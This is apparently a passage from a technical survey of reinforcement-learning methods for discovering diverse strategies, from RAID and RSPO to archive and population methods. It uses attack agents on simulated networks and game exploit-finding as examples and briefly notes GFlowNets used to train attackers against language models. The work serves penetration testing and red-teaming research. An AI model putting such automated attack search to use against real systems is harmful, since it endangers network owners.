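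The agent controls one forward who faces the goalkeeper alone. It has the same controls as a human player, with two joysticks for skating and handling the hockey stick and five buttons for feints. It acts only on every fifth frame, and the program smooths its joystick movements, so that it can't rely on superhuman reactions. It gets a reward for each goal and smaller rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots with a good chance of scoring. The training algorithm is Soft Actor-Critic, which includes an entropy bonus. Training ends when the agent scores in 90 percent of its attempts or hasn't improved for 50,000 steps.

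The trained agent then plays until it has scored 100 goals. RAID records the average position of the shots and the most common type of shot, such as a backhand. After that, a goal earns nothing if it comes from within 2 metres of a recorded position and uses the same type of shot. The next agent starts from scratch. In symbols, if z is the type and position of a shot, the reward is

r(z) = 0 if z is similar to a recorded strategy, and the ordinary reward otherwise.

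The rule stays the same while an agent trains, so each training run is ordinary reinforcement learning. Fuchs and colleagues preferred this to methods that learn a measure of diversity along with the policies, because those methods can be unstable. They also wanted a setting that testers without training in machine learning could understand. The 2-metre radius came from the game's development team, but a tester who finds the results too similar can raise it to 4 metres. A tester who already knows some exploits can add them to the list before the first run.

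As a baseline, 20 agents were trained independently with the full reward, and each settled on one of two patterns. Nine took a snapshot from the left of the goal, and 11 took a backhand shot from the right. RAID was then run with two different seeds. In ten iterations it found both patterns and eight more strategies that met the 2-metre rule. One run stopped there, after 14 hours.

The descriptor covers only the shot, but the agents' movements before the shot also varied. In one run, two agents approached almost the same place from opposite sides and shot from there, one with a backhand and the other with a snapshot. However, the rule would have excluded a new approach that ended in a shot already found.

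The development team recognised six of the strategies from the first RAID run as exploits that human testers had already found. These were still in the game because the experiment used an outdated version. This is good evidence that RAID finds weaknesses people care about. It is less informative about how many RAID misses, since the paper doesn't give the total number of exploits the testers had found.

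The other run continued for 30 iterations and took 48 hours. RAID kept a strategy only if the agent scored in at least 10 percent of its attempts, because a weaker agent might have got stuck, and a later one might do better from the same position. All of the first ten iterations passed, then six of the next ten and three of the last ten, for a total of 19 strategies. The researchers stopped because the last 11 iterations had produced only three. Each of those three took about six hours of computing, compared with an average of 1.6 hours for each of the first ten. The total also depends on the rule for what counts as a different strategy, since a wider radius or a descriptor without the type of shot would presumably have given fewer.

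Fuchs and colleagues report several failures, including agents that scored without taking a shot. The program originally recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it did not record these goals, and the next agent could earn the full reward for them again. The final version uses the puck's last position before the goal in such cases. Nobody had thought of a goal without a shot when writing the first rule, and a search for unknown attacks is likely to produce other cases that nobody planned for.

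Another agent shot from one of two places, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots came from outside the 2-metre circle around its average shooting position. Later agents still got the full reward for shooting from those positions. If an agent shoots equally often from two places 5 metres apart, the average lies 2.5 metres from each, and the circle covers neither. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters before recording them. Storing all 100 shots and excluding anything near any of them would also work, but a single lucky shot could then block a strategy that no agent had properly explored.

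The two runs also found partly different strategies. For example, the eighth strategy in each run never appeared in the other. So failing to find an exploit after a repair doesn't prove the repair worked, because the search may have missed it by chance. Running the old agent against the repaired goalkeeper doesn't prove it either, because a small change to the game can make a trained agent fail even when the exploit still works. To check the repair, a person has to try to repeat the exploit by hand. A person also has to judge which strategies are exploits, since the designers may have intended some of these ways of scoring.

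These results come from one game and two seeds, and they compare RAID only with restarts, so they don't show whether it is better than other methods for finding several strategies. Fuchs and colleagues say that RAID depends on how well the underlying algorithm explores once the old strategies stop earning reward. The agent had helpful intermediate rewards, so a network attack that gives a reward only at the end would be a much harder test.

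### Switching the reward for each run

RAID needs someone who can say what makes two shots similar. Reward-Switching Policy Optimization (RSPO), the 2022 method of Zhou and colleagues, needs no such rule because it compares each run with the earlier policies themselves. If π_j is an earlier policy, a run gets the score

D_j = − Σ log π_j(a | s),

where the sum covers every step. The score is low if π_j would probably have taken the same actions and high if it would not. When the score reaches a threshold δ for every earlier policy, the run earns the ordinary task reward. Otherwise it earns no task reward, and each action a earns a novelty reward proportional to −log π_j(a | s) for every earlier policy that the run resembles too closely. The agent therefore first learns to get away from the old strategies and then learns to succeed.

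Zhou and colleagues avoid adding a novelty reward to the task reward in every run because the agent would then have a reason to keep acting strangely at the expense of success. They also tried rejecting familiar runs without rewarding novelty. In the game Monster-Hunt, most runs then remained too similar to the old strategy throughout training, so the agent had little to learn from.

Under this measure, an agent can earn the full reward for an old attack by adding a little noise to it, as the office example shows. Suppose the old policy takes the file-server route, gives each correct action a probability of 0.9, and divides the rest among 299 other actions. A repeat of the route scores 0.3 and the administrator route scores about 40, so a threshold of 10 separates them. But a repeat with two pointless scans added scores about 16, so it also passes.

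The score also grows with the length of the run. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold equal to the average score of a random policy. That would be about 800 in the office, where a random run usually lasts all 100 steps, and the five-action attack's score would never reach it. Their robot experiments avoided this problem because the episodes had a fixed length. In a simulator that ends the episode when an attack succeeds, the threshold would have to account for the length of the episode.

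RSPO handles an agent with two distinct behaviors better than RAID does. The old policy gives both behaviors a high probability, so RSPO gives both a low novelty score and withholds the task reward when either is repeated. RAID reduces the old policy to one average position, which loses the distinction between the two behaviors.

RSPO's results were good for their time. One test had four targets, and in its hardest version the targets with higher rewards were much smaller. RSPO found all four within four iterations and was the only method tested that learned to reach the smallest. In Monster-Hunt, where ordinary training learned only to eat apples, RSPO found four kinds of strategy in 20 iterations: eating apples, waiting for the monster in a corner, waiting at an edge, and chasing it together. Chasing gives the highest reward, but RSPO missed it when the novelty reward depended only on actions,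 because there are very many ways to wait. To find it, RSPO needed a second novelty reward for reaching situations where a model trained on the old policy's runs predicted the task reward badly.

On the harder of two StarCraft II maps, two large machines fight 64 small enemies. Six iterations produced six winning strategies. In one, the machines shot from a cliff while the enemies wandered below. In another, one machine blocked a pass and drew the attack while the other fired from a distance. The median win rate was 98.4 percent. Zhou and colleagues counted the strategies by watching replays because they knew of no accepted measure for such a game.

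### Comparing situations instead of actions

In 2023, Fu and colleagues changed what the method compares. In one of their examples, a football player stands idle at the back of the field. If this player starts pressing buttons at random, a measure based on actions shows a large change, even though the team plays exactly as before.

Comparing which states two policies visit removes this problem, but it leaves another. Imagine three paths across a grid. Two run close together along the upper edge without sharing a square, and the third runs along the lower edge. A measure of overlap makes all three equally different, because no two share a square. Fu and colleagues therefore take the distance between states into account. In their method, SIPO, a simple version of the novelty reward for a state s is the average of

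− exp( −‖s − s′‖² / 2σ² )

over the states s′ that an earlier policy visited. The agent loses nearly 1 for a state very close to all of these and almost nothing for a distant one. The setting σ determines how quickly the penalty fades. Another version uses a trained network to judge the difference. SIPO adds these rewards to the task reward and raises their weight for as long as the new policy is too close to an old one.

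The football tests compared the methods by the number of distinct passing routes they found, where a route is the order in which players received the ball. Each method trained four policies, and the table gives the average number of routes over three seeds.

| Scenario | Restarts | RSPO | SIPO, formula | SIPO, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Counterattack | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
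| Corner | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

RSPO did worse than plain restarts in two of the three scenarios, probably because many actions in football change nothing. With ten policies in the three-against-one scenario, RSPO found 2.3 routes and the two versions of SIPO found 4.3 and 5.7. Adding the players' actions to SIPO's description of the state made the results worse in the larger scenarios. For corners, the average fell from 2.7 routes to 1.0.

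Fu and colleagues adopted the count of passing routes after the entropy measure disagreed with what they saw in the replays. That was reasonable, but they chose the measure after seeing some of the results. With only three seeds, differences of a few tenths also mean little. The variety sometimes lowered performance. In the counterattack, policies from the trained-network version won 41 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for restarts, though the formula version won 70 percent.

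A network simulator has no obvious equivalent of distance on a football field. Counting the machines whose condition differs between two states would give ten scanned printers more weight than control of the file server. SIPO still found three routes when the researchers added random numbers to the state, so the trained-network version can ignore some irrelevant detail. Someone would still have to check that it doesn't also ignore an important machine.

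Finding strategies one at a time can also fail because the first choice can rule out later ones. Suppose strategies lie on a line from 0 to 10, where the middle one earns a reward of 10 and the two at the ends earn 9 each. If the goal is to find two strategies at least 10 apart, only the two ends qualify, but a search that takes the best strategy first picks the middle and can't find a second one far enough away. If the required distance is 5, the same search picks the middle and one end, for a total reward of 19 rather than the 18 from the two ends.

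Fu and colleagues prove that if the required distance is halved, choosing the best allowed strategy at each turn earns at least as much in total as the best set chosen jointly under the full distance. Each choice can rule out at most one member of the joint set, because two members within half the distance of the same strategy would be too close to each other. The proof assumes that every training run finds the best strategy still allowed, which real training often fails to do. But joint training has difficulties too. In a small test with five landmarks to find, it reached 2.2 on average, compared with 4.5 for one-at-a-time training.

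Training agents one after another also takes time that extra computers can't save, because each agent can be trained only after the previous one is finished. *Trajectory First* (2025) avoids part of this delay by first finding varied successful runs and then training a whole set of policies to reproduce them.

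## Searching for many strategies at once

Several methods look for all the strategies in a single training run, instead of waiting for one agent to finish before training the next. Some train a population of policies together and reward them for differing. Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of the best solution found for each kind of behaviour. Other methods train a single policy to produce each solution with a probability that depends on that solution's reward.

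### Policies that train together

One population method, DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need", 2018), ignores the task reward altogether. It numbers its policies from 1 to n, picks a number z at random for each episode, and lets policy z act. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and guesses z. The reward is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right number and p(z) is 1/n. With ten policies, a state that only one of them visits is worth log 10, or about 2.3, and a state that all ten visit equally often is worth 0. The average of this reward is the mutual information between states and policies, which measures how much a state reveals about the policy that reached it. DIAYN adds an entropy bonus to keep the actions varied.

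On the office network, this reward would favour the wrong behaviour. Every successful attack ends at the payroll server, so reaching it earns no reward. Ten policies that each scan a different printer could earn nearly 2.3 at every step after the scan without attacking anything. No policy can average more than log n, which is about 2.3 for ten policies, so becoming more different would earn them almost no extra reward.

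In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) identified another weakness by proving that DIAYN's objective is a convex function of how a policy divides its time among states. Training to maximise a convex function can end at different local maxima depending on where it starts, so it may produce a less varied set of policies than it could have. They acknowledged that the other local maxima may be nearly as good in practice. They also studied an alternative objective, which is to find the set of policies that performs best under the worst possible reward, and showed that a single policy can reach its maximum.

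Their remedy was to maximise variety directly, among policies that still do well at the task. The 2021 method added policies one at a time. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, trained the whole set together. Let φ(s, a) be a list of numbers that describes one step, and let ψ be the average of φ over everything a policy does. (If later steps count for less, ψ is known as the policy's successor features.) DOMiNO looks for policies that

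maximise ½ · Σᵢ minⱼ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖², subject to vᵢ ≥ α · v*,

where vᵢ is the task reward of policy i and v* that of the best policy. Each policy should be as far as possible from its nearest neighbour while earning at least a share α of the best reward.

This objective gives policy i a diversity reward at every step,

r_d = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ),

where j is its nearest neighbour. Suppose φ has two entries for the office, which show whether the agent controls the file server and whether it controls the administrator's computer. If policy 1 averages (0.6, 0.1) and policy 2 averages (0.4, 0.2), the difference for policy 2 is (−0.2, 0.1). Policy 2 then earns 0.1 for each step on which it controls the administrator's computer and loses 0.2 for each step on which it controls the file server. A variant multiplies the reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the neighbour, so that the push stops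 at a chosen distance ℓ₀.

Each policy has its own weight that balances the diversity reward against the task reward. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) explains that training shifts towards the task when a policy falls below the threshold and towards diversity when it is above. One policy trains on the task reward alone and is used to estimate v*.

The choice of α can exclude a strategy. The administrator route earns 81 percent of what the file-server route earns, so a policy that always takes it is ruled out when α is 0.9. But the constraint applies to averages, so a policy could still take that route in up to 53 percent of its episodes. It could also use the file server 90 percent of the time and fail in some unusual way in the rest. A good value of α depends on how much worse the other strategies are, which nobody knows before the search.

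In tests on a simulated two-legged walker, ten DOMiNO policies with α at 0.9 learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, with one leg raised, or while stamping. Zahavy and colleagues then changed the walker's body or surroundings, tried each policy ten times, and kept the best. The chosen policy did no better than a single ordinary policy after small changes, but earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward after large ones. They didn't compare DOMiNO as a whole with earlier methods.

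### Rewards that move during training

In a population, the reward for a given behaviour changes whenever another policy changes. Suppose policy 2 earns a diversity reward for using the administrator's computer because policy 1, its nearest neighbour, stays at the file server. If training then moves policy 1 to the administrator's computer to make it more different from policy 3, the same actions may start to lower policy 2's reward. The network that predicts policy 2's future rewards was trained on rewards that no longer apply.

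DOMiNO uses running averages to slow these changes, but it has no proof that training converges. The theory behind it covers minimising a convex function, and Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that maximising the distance between policies is not a convex minimisation problem. They rely on experiments instead.

In *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX*, Leon, Riccio and colleagues (2024) criticise both versions of DOMiNO. One stores a running average of φ for each policy, which is stable but needs a separate average for every task. The other trains a network to estimate ψ, which avoids storing these averages but adds another quantity to learn that changes during training. They also argue that DOMiNO's constraint can suppress behaviour that needs much exploration before it earns reward.

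Their main evidence comes from the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where DOMiNO's policies all drove in much the same way, even with α at 0.01, when a policy needed only 1 percent of the best reward. The researchers' own method, DUPLEX, found competitive policies with different driving styles. It rescales the diversity reward as task performance changes and replaces the strict constraint with a gradual one. A policy exactly at the threshold gets half of the diversity reward, and one far below it gets almost none. With the threshold at zero, the most varied policies failed to finish the lap, in different ways.

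The racing results come from only three training runs, each at least a week long, but they are enough to show that a loose constraint doesn't guarantee variety. Leon and colleagues leave open whether DUPLEX could produce more than twenty meaningfully different policies.

### Keeping the best of each kind

The standard archive method, MAP-Elites (2015), resembles Go-Explore but stores whole policies instead of paths to states. It works as follows:

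1. Divide the range of behaviour into cells.
2. Pick a stored policy and change its weights slightly at random.
3. Run the new policy and record its return and its cell.
4. Store the new policy if the cell is empty or if it does better than the policy already there.

Suppose the office archive has four cells, one for each combination of the machine taken over (file server or administrator's computer) and the technique used on it (software flaw or reused password). The table tracks six candidates. Some take one or two unnecessary actions, which lowers their return.

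| Candidate | Parent | Machine and technique | Return | Outcome | Total of best returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | File server, flaw | 6.6 | Stored | 6.6 |
| B | A | File server, flaw | 8.1 | Replaces A | 8.1 |
| C | B | File server, password | 7.3 | Stored | 15.4 |
| D | C | Administrator, password | 6.6 | Stored | 22.0 |
| E | D | Administrator, flaw | 0 | Stored | 22.0 |
| F | B | File server, flaw | 7.3 | Discarded | 22.0 |

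A search for the single best policy would have discarded C because B already did better, so it would not have found D by this path. E takes over the administrator's computer but never reaches the payroll server. The archive keeps E anyway, and a later change to E may complete the attack.

The last column is the QD score, the usual measure for this kind of search:

QD score = Σ over occupied cells of the best return in the cell.

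The score rises when the search fills a new cell or improves an old one, but it doesn't show which happened. Forty cells with a return of 1 each give a score of 40, which is higher than the 32.4 from four cells with a return of 8.1 each. Scores from different grids are not comparable, because a finer grid has more cells to add up.

The archive's main weakness is its size. With ten divisions per feature, two features make 100 cells and eight make 100 million, and each cell may hold a whole neural network. Random changes also improve a large network slowly, since most of them make it worse.

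*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions that add policy gradients. PGA-ME mixes random changes with gradient steps. PPGA uses PPO to estimate which weight changes would raise the return and which would change each feature of the behaviour, then searches for combinations of these changes that improve the archive. DCG-ME also trains one policy that takes a desired behaviour as input, so a single network can reproduce many of the archived behaviours.

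### Archives that learn their own descriptor

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) builds the descriptor from how often a policy takes each action in each state. It computes many random wave-like functions of each state-action pair and averages their values over the policy's runs. The distance between two policies' averages approximates a standard measure of how much their state-action frequencies differ. An archive needs only a few features, so AutoQD keeps the directions in which the stored policies' averages vary most, giving better policies more weight. It recomputes these directions periodically as the archive grows.

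AutoQD had the highest average QD score on all six simulated robot tasks in its evaluation, with three seeds each. Each score came from placing a method's policies in a shared grid, which used descriptors that people had designed for each robot. On the four-legged Ant, for example, AutoQD scored 3.6 million, compared with 1.8 million for a search that used the hand-designed descriptor from the start. The learned descriptor therefore improved coverage even of the features that people had chosen.

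AutoQD came first on only four of the six tasks on a measure that combines quality and variety. Its policies for the HalfCheetah robot included many slow ways of sliding forward, and its descriptor for Walker2d concentrated on the feet. The measure may favour AutoQD because it uses the same kind of embedding, though with a separate random sample.

Like AURORA's descriptor, this one could miss a single reused password, because it keeps only the directions with the most variation. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also warn that a highly random environment may need many runs per policy, which would be a problem in simulators where exploits succeed by chance.

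A language model can propose the descriptor instead. In EliteReplay, a method by Moussa and colleagues, a model does this before training starts. It reads some correct database queries and lists possible approaches, including ones absent from the examples. A program then defines the cells by combining a query's approach with its structural features, such as whether it joins tables. EliteReplay kept more correct queries than other training methods.

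The search then picks an approach to try, preferably one missing from the archive, and a stored query that uses a different approach. It prompts the untrained base model to write a new query using the chosen approach. A correct query goes into the cell for the approach it actually uses. A shorter query replaces a longer one in the same cell. The search more than doubled the number of occupied cells compared with the initial samples.

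During training, EliteReplay minimises

L = 0.95 · L_GRPO + 0.05 · L_replay,

where L_replay is low when the model gives a high probability to the archived queries. On Spider, a benchmark with databases that the model had not trained on, EliteReplay produced 9.4 distinct correct strategies per question in 128 samples, compared with 5.3 for the best alternative. On questions with two valid readings, its samples covered both for 27.0 percent of questions and the best alternative's for 14.2 percent. But the untrained model covered both for 37.0 percent, so replay only reduced the loss.

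### Spreading out without a grid

A grid can also be too coarse to guide the search. Ten thousand cells give ten divisions per feature when there are four features, but fewer than two when there are sixteen. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, do without cells. They treat each solution as a lamp that lights up the behaviour around it. If solution n has quality fₙ and behaviour bₙ, the value at any point b is

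v(b) = maxₙ fₙ · exp( −‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ² ),

and the soft QD score is the integral of v over all possible behaviour. As σ shrinks, the score approaches the ordinary QD score on a fine grid, apart from a constant factor.

The integral is hard to compute, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises a lower bound that is proportional to

S = Σ fₙ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) · exp( −‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ² ),

where the second sum covers every pair and ℓ controls how far the repulsion reaches. Two solutions of quality 1 with identical behaviour contribute 2 − 1 = 1, no more than one of them alone. At a distance of ℓ they contribute 1.63, and far apart nearly 2. Weak solutions repel each other less, so they can improve first and spread out later.

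One test was to arrange coloured circles to resemble a target image, with five features describing the style. SQUAD's average quality was 83.4, compared with 74.8 for CMA-MAEGA, a leading archive method. SQUAD also had a higher effective number of distinct solutions, 5.5 compared with 3.9, although CMA-MAEGA covered slightly more cells. On an artificial problem, archive methods were slightly ahead with four features. SQUAD was ahead with sixteen, though its lead was clear on the combined measure of quality and variety and unclear on the QD score.

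SQUAD needs the derivatives of quality and behaviour, which a network simulator doesn't provide. The 2026 method of Hedayatian and colleagues, RePPO, replaces them with policy gradients. It works when the behaviour is an expected sum of signals m(s, a) from single steps, such as the number of times the agent uses a password. The gradient of S for one policy then equals an ordinary policy gradient with the reward

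r̃ = W · r + c · m(s, a),

where c points away from similar policies and W is the value of improving this one.

The exact formula has a surprising flaw. If all policies have equal quality,

W = 1 − ½ · Σ exp( −‖b − bᵢ‖² / ℓ² ),

where the sum covers the other policies. With four identical policies, W is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so the objective rewards a policy for getting worse at the task. Hedayatian and colleagues found that this could push policies into useless behaviour from which they rarely recovered. RePPO therefore fixes W at 1. The repulsion also disappears when two policies behave in exactly the same way, because then no direction leads apart, so the population needs some initial differences.

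RePPO reduces the problem of moving rewards by training separate networks to predict the task reward and each behaviour signal. None of these signals depends on the other policies, so the predictions don't go out of date when another policy changes. The population affects only the weights that combine the predictions, and these weights stay fixed during each update. RePPO also smooths the estimates of each policy's behaviour and limits the strength of the repulsion.

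On four simulated robots, RePPO trained 32 policies with 2.05 billion steps in total and compared them with 32 independent PPO policies and four archive methods. Its policies had the highest product of average quality and variety on every robot, though one archive method tied with them on HalfCheetah. The independent policies mostly converged on the same behaviour. The archives held varied policies, but many were weak because training was spread over thousands of cells. The evaluation dropped policies that scored below 10 percent of the best (25 percent on Ant) and averaged the rest. That method suits someone who wants a few good policies, but someone looking for weaknesses may also want to know about attacks that work only occasionally.

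In the Atari game Seaquest, all the independent policies patrolled near the sea floor, while populations of eight RePPO policies spread across different depths. This variety also led to a better solution. In four of the five runs, the best policy in each population stayed just below the surface and scored more than any independent policy.

Hedayatian and colleagues also trained populations of five language models on maths problems. With Qwen3-1.7B, the effective number of writing styles rose from 1.04 for independent training to 1.85, while the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 42.3 to 41.3 percent. With Granite-4.1-3B, the number of styles rose from 1.03 to 2.57, with a similar fall in first-attempt accuracy. The descriptor recorded features such as computer code, formatting and explicit checking, and the models differed mostly in how they presented their solutions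 rather than in how they solved the problems. An attacker trained with such a descriptor might learn five ways of wording the same attack.

### Sampling by reward

A single policy can also hold many strategies if training asks for a spread of solutions instead of the best one. An entropy bonus of strength τ does this, and over complete solutions x its ideal policy is again

p(x) ∝ e^(r(x)/τ).

This holds for whole sequences of actions if the simulator is deterministic. The usable range of τ shrinks as the number of failing options grows, and a short calculation gives the size of the reduction.

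Suppose the best strategy has reward 1 and there are N failing options with reward 0. The best strategy has weight e^(1/τ) and the failures together have weight N. For the strategy to outweigh them,

e^(1/τ) > N, so τ < 1 / ln N.

Now add another strategy whose reward is lower by g. At τ = 1/ln N, the best strategy is more probable by a factor of

e^(g/τ) = e^(g · ln N) = N^g.

A lower τ makes the ratio larger still.

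| Failing options N | Highest useful τ | Reward gap g | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.072 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 10¹² | 0.036 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 10¹² | 0.036 | 0.19 | 190 |
| 10³⁶ | 0.012 | 0.05 | 63 |
| 10³⁶ | 0.012 | 0.1 | 4,000 |

The gap of 0.19 is between the office's two routes, with the better one scaled to 1. With 10¹² failing options, the administrator route would appear about once for every 190 uses of the file server route, and half of all attempts would still fail.

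How low τ must be depends on how rare success is, not on the size of the space. If M solutions succeed with rewards close to 1, τ only has to be below 1/ln(N/M). A space of 10³⁶ messages in which one in a million works therefore has the same bound on τ as a space of a million messages with a single success. Masks help because they remove failures and leave the successes, which makes success less rare.

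Giving every success a reward of 1 and every failure 0 avoids the problem, because g is then 0 and the ratio is 1 whatever the size of the space. But the policy then spreads its probability evenly over sequences rather than strategies, so a strategy that the agent can carry out in 360 different orders gets 360 times the probability of one with a single order. Correcting for this, or at least counting the results, still requires some kind of descriptor.

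Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, introduced in 2021, aim for

p(x) ∝ R(x),

where R is a reward that can't be negative. They build a solution step by step and learn a "flow" for each step, like water through branching pipes. Training makes the flow into each partial solution equal the flow out of it, and the flow into each finished solution equal its reward. If failures earn exactly zero, the office's routes get 55 and 45 percent of the probability.

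Training often uses the logarithm of R, so failures need a small positive reward. If each of 10¹² failures receives a reward of one millionth, their total weight is 10⁶, and a strategy with reward 1 would appear about once in a million samples. Training on R² instead makes the total weight of the failures equal to the weight of that strategy. The best strategy is then only 1.11 times as probable as one with reward 0.95, compared with 4 times under the exponential rule.

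Most of this advantage comes from the reward scale. Entropy-regularised training with reward log R and τ = 1 also aims at p ∝ R when each solution can arise in only one way. When several paths lead to the same solution, entropy-regularised training counts the full reward once for each path, while a GFlowNet divides a single reward among them. If a solution is defined as an unordered set of actions, all 360 sequences share the probability of one strategy. This works only if the order of actions doesn't affect the simulator's result, and basic GFlowNets also assume that actions have no random outcomes.

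Both formulas describe the result of perfect training, but a policy learns only from solutions it has sampled, so it can miss some strategies. Researchers have nevertheless used GFlowNets to train attackers against language models, where each message has only one word order and sampling takes little compute.

### Compared with searching one at a time

Each family avoids some of the costs of one-at-a-time search, but adds others.

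| Method | Computing | Stability | Need for a descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | A full training run per strategy, in sequence | The reward stays the same within each run | A similarity rule, or a comparison with earlier policies |
| Population | All policies in parallel, with the number fixed in advance | Each policy's reward changes with the others | Features that describe each step |
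| Archive | Many evaluations in parallel, and storage for every cell | Stored solutions survive, but a learned descriptor can change the cells | A few features, chosen or learned |
| Sampling by reward | One policy | Sensitive to τ and to the scale of the reward | None for training, but one for counting strategies |

Training a population of policies together is useful when computers are plentiful and time is short, because ten policies could finish in about the time of the slowest one. However, someone has to choose the number of policies in advance, while one-at-a-time search can continue until it stops finding anything new. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also observe that methods with a fixed number of policies tend to scale poorly as that number grows.

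An archive is better for a broad survey with a short descriptor. Unlike a population, it can be used without knowing how many strategies exist, and it can keep a partial attack until a later candidate completes it. Hedayatian and colleagues agree that archives remain better suited than RePPO to exhaustive coverage. Gradient-based versions should be more efficient with large networks, but combining them with AutoQD's changing descriptor may make training unstable.

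Sampling by reward suits targets where scoring many complete attempts takes few resources and nobody can say in advance what makes two attacks different. It would be a poor first choice for a network where success is very rare and the interesting routes differ substantially in reward.

There is little evidence that these methods work in large action spaces. The robots in these tests have at most a few dozen motors, and although each motor can take any value within a range, nearby values have similar effects. Atari has at most 18 actions, and the racing agents control a car. The language models choose from a very large set of word fragments, but they start out able to write plausible solutions. None of these tests required an agent to find a rare sequence among thousands of unrelated actions, as it would have to on a large network.

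None of the 2024–2026 studies compared its method with one-at-a-time search either. RePPO's improvement over independent training shows that repulsion helps, but excluding earlier strategies one by one might help as much. In Fu and colleagues' test, one-at-a-time training found about twice as many landmarks as joint training. That was only one test, and it used an older joint method. But until someone repeats the comparison with newer joint methods, one-at-a-time search is simpler and a reasonable place to start if there is enough time to run it.

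## Evidence from simulated networks and games

Studies of attack agents on simulated networks usually report how much reward the agent earned or how few actions it needed, and some also report how many machines it took over. Hardly any count distinct strategies. Better evidence of distinct strategies comes from games, where people can watch a replay and see that the agent is doing something new.

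### Reward and speed

*Hacking Distributed Energy Resource Power Plant Infrastructure using Reinforcement Learning* (Fragkos and Jones, 2026) models the control network of a solar power plant in NASim, with five machines and 50 possible actions. DQN and a close variant finished their tasks in fewer than 28 actions, while brute force and random choice took more than 200. Both agents were tested on the network they trained on, so the result doesn't show that they could attack another one. It also can't show much about variety, because the firewall rules force every successful attack on an inverter through the same two machines, first the one exposed to the internet and then the plant's controller.

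Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, used three small scenarios with a known perfect attack path and trained more than 4,000 agents to find good settings. A3C, a policy-gradient method, solved every stage of the test, including versions of the scenarios not seen in training, and needed fewer actions on average than a hand-written decision tree. DQN failed every stage, and Fragkos and Jones found that the version supplied with NASim didn't converge until they changed how it explored. These results are useful evidence about learning, but an agent that matches a perfect path has found only one strategy.

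### CLAP

CLAP, which Yang and Liu presented in a 2022 preprint, is one of the few network attackers designed to produce varied attacks. It trains with PPO and uses random network distillation for its exploration bonus. It also has a learned penalty on repeated actions and a critic that balances two objectives.

The penalty depends on a list of counts, where cᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen action i since the episode began. Two small networks look at the state and decide how much weight to give these counts and how much to give the policy's own scores. Training also reduces an extra loss,

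L = Σ min(aᵢ, cᵢ),

where aᵢ is the policy's present output for action i. If aᵢ is a probability, an untried action adds nothing to the loss and an action tried once adds its whole probability. Further tries add no more, because a probability can't exceed 1. The loss therefore moves the policy towards actions it hasn't used yet, much as a human tester turns to a newly discovered part of the network.

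Yang and Liu call this a coverage mechanism, but it tracks only the actions within one episode, and the counts reset to zero in the next. On the office network, the penalty would stop the agent from scanning the same printer twice on its way to the file server, but the agent could take the file-server route in every episode without a penalty for repeating it.

The tests in NASim used networks of 8, 16 and 23 machines and measured reward and the number of actions per episode. On the smallest network, every method learned the best policy. On the 16-machine network, plain DQN learned nothing and an improved version became unstable. The value-based methods learned faster where they worked, but CLAP was more stable, especially on the larger networks. Yang and Liu then changed the CAGE simulator so that each action had a precondition, and compared CLAP only with the hierarchical method of Tran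 and colleagues, because the others did so poorly. In this comparison, which measured only speed, the hierarchical agent soon stopped improving at a mediocre solution, while CLAP went on to use fewer actions.

The variety in attack strategies comes from the critic. In a further version of CAGE, the agent received two separate rewards, one for taking the target in few actions and the other for the number of machines on which it raised its level of access. A tester might want the fastest attack, the broadest one, or something in between. Training a separate policy for each of several weighted sums of the two rewards can miss some of these trade-offs entirely.

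| Policy | Speed | Breadth | Weighted sum, equal weights | Largest weighted shortfall, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Thorough | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

No policy here beats another on both objectives, so all three are reasonable choices. However, training on a weighted sum will never choose the intermediate policy, because its sum is 4 whatever the weights and one of the other two always scores at least 5. On a graph of speed against breadth, the intermediate policy lies below the straight line between the other two, so the front of best trade-offs is concave, meaning that it bends inwards.

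The Chebyshev method measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point, here 10 on both objectives, and looks only at the worse of the two weighted shortfalls:

max( w · |10 − speed|, (1 − w) · |10 − breadth| ).

A smaller shortfall is better. With equal weights, the intermediate policy has a shortfall of 3 and the others have 5, so it is the best. It remains the best for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

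The intermediate policy gives someone looking for different attacks a third one, whereas tossing a coin between the direct and thorough policies produces only the two familiar ones. Someone who cares only about averages doesn't need the intermediate policy, because the coin toss gives an average of 5 on both objectives.

Yang and Liu trained agents with many weightings and found that the Chebyshev set was better than the set from weighted sums. PPO's critic normally estimates a value, which should be high, but CLAP replaces that value with the shortfall, which should be low. The preprint doesn't explain how CLAP deals with the sign.

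The result also distinguishes agents only by how many actions they used and how much access they gained, which is narrower than counting attack strategies. Two very different routes that each gain access to two machines in five actions share one point on the graph, while a familiar route extended to one more machine gets a separate point. A tester who fixed every weakness exploited by the agents in the Chebyshev set might therefore still leave several routes open.

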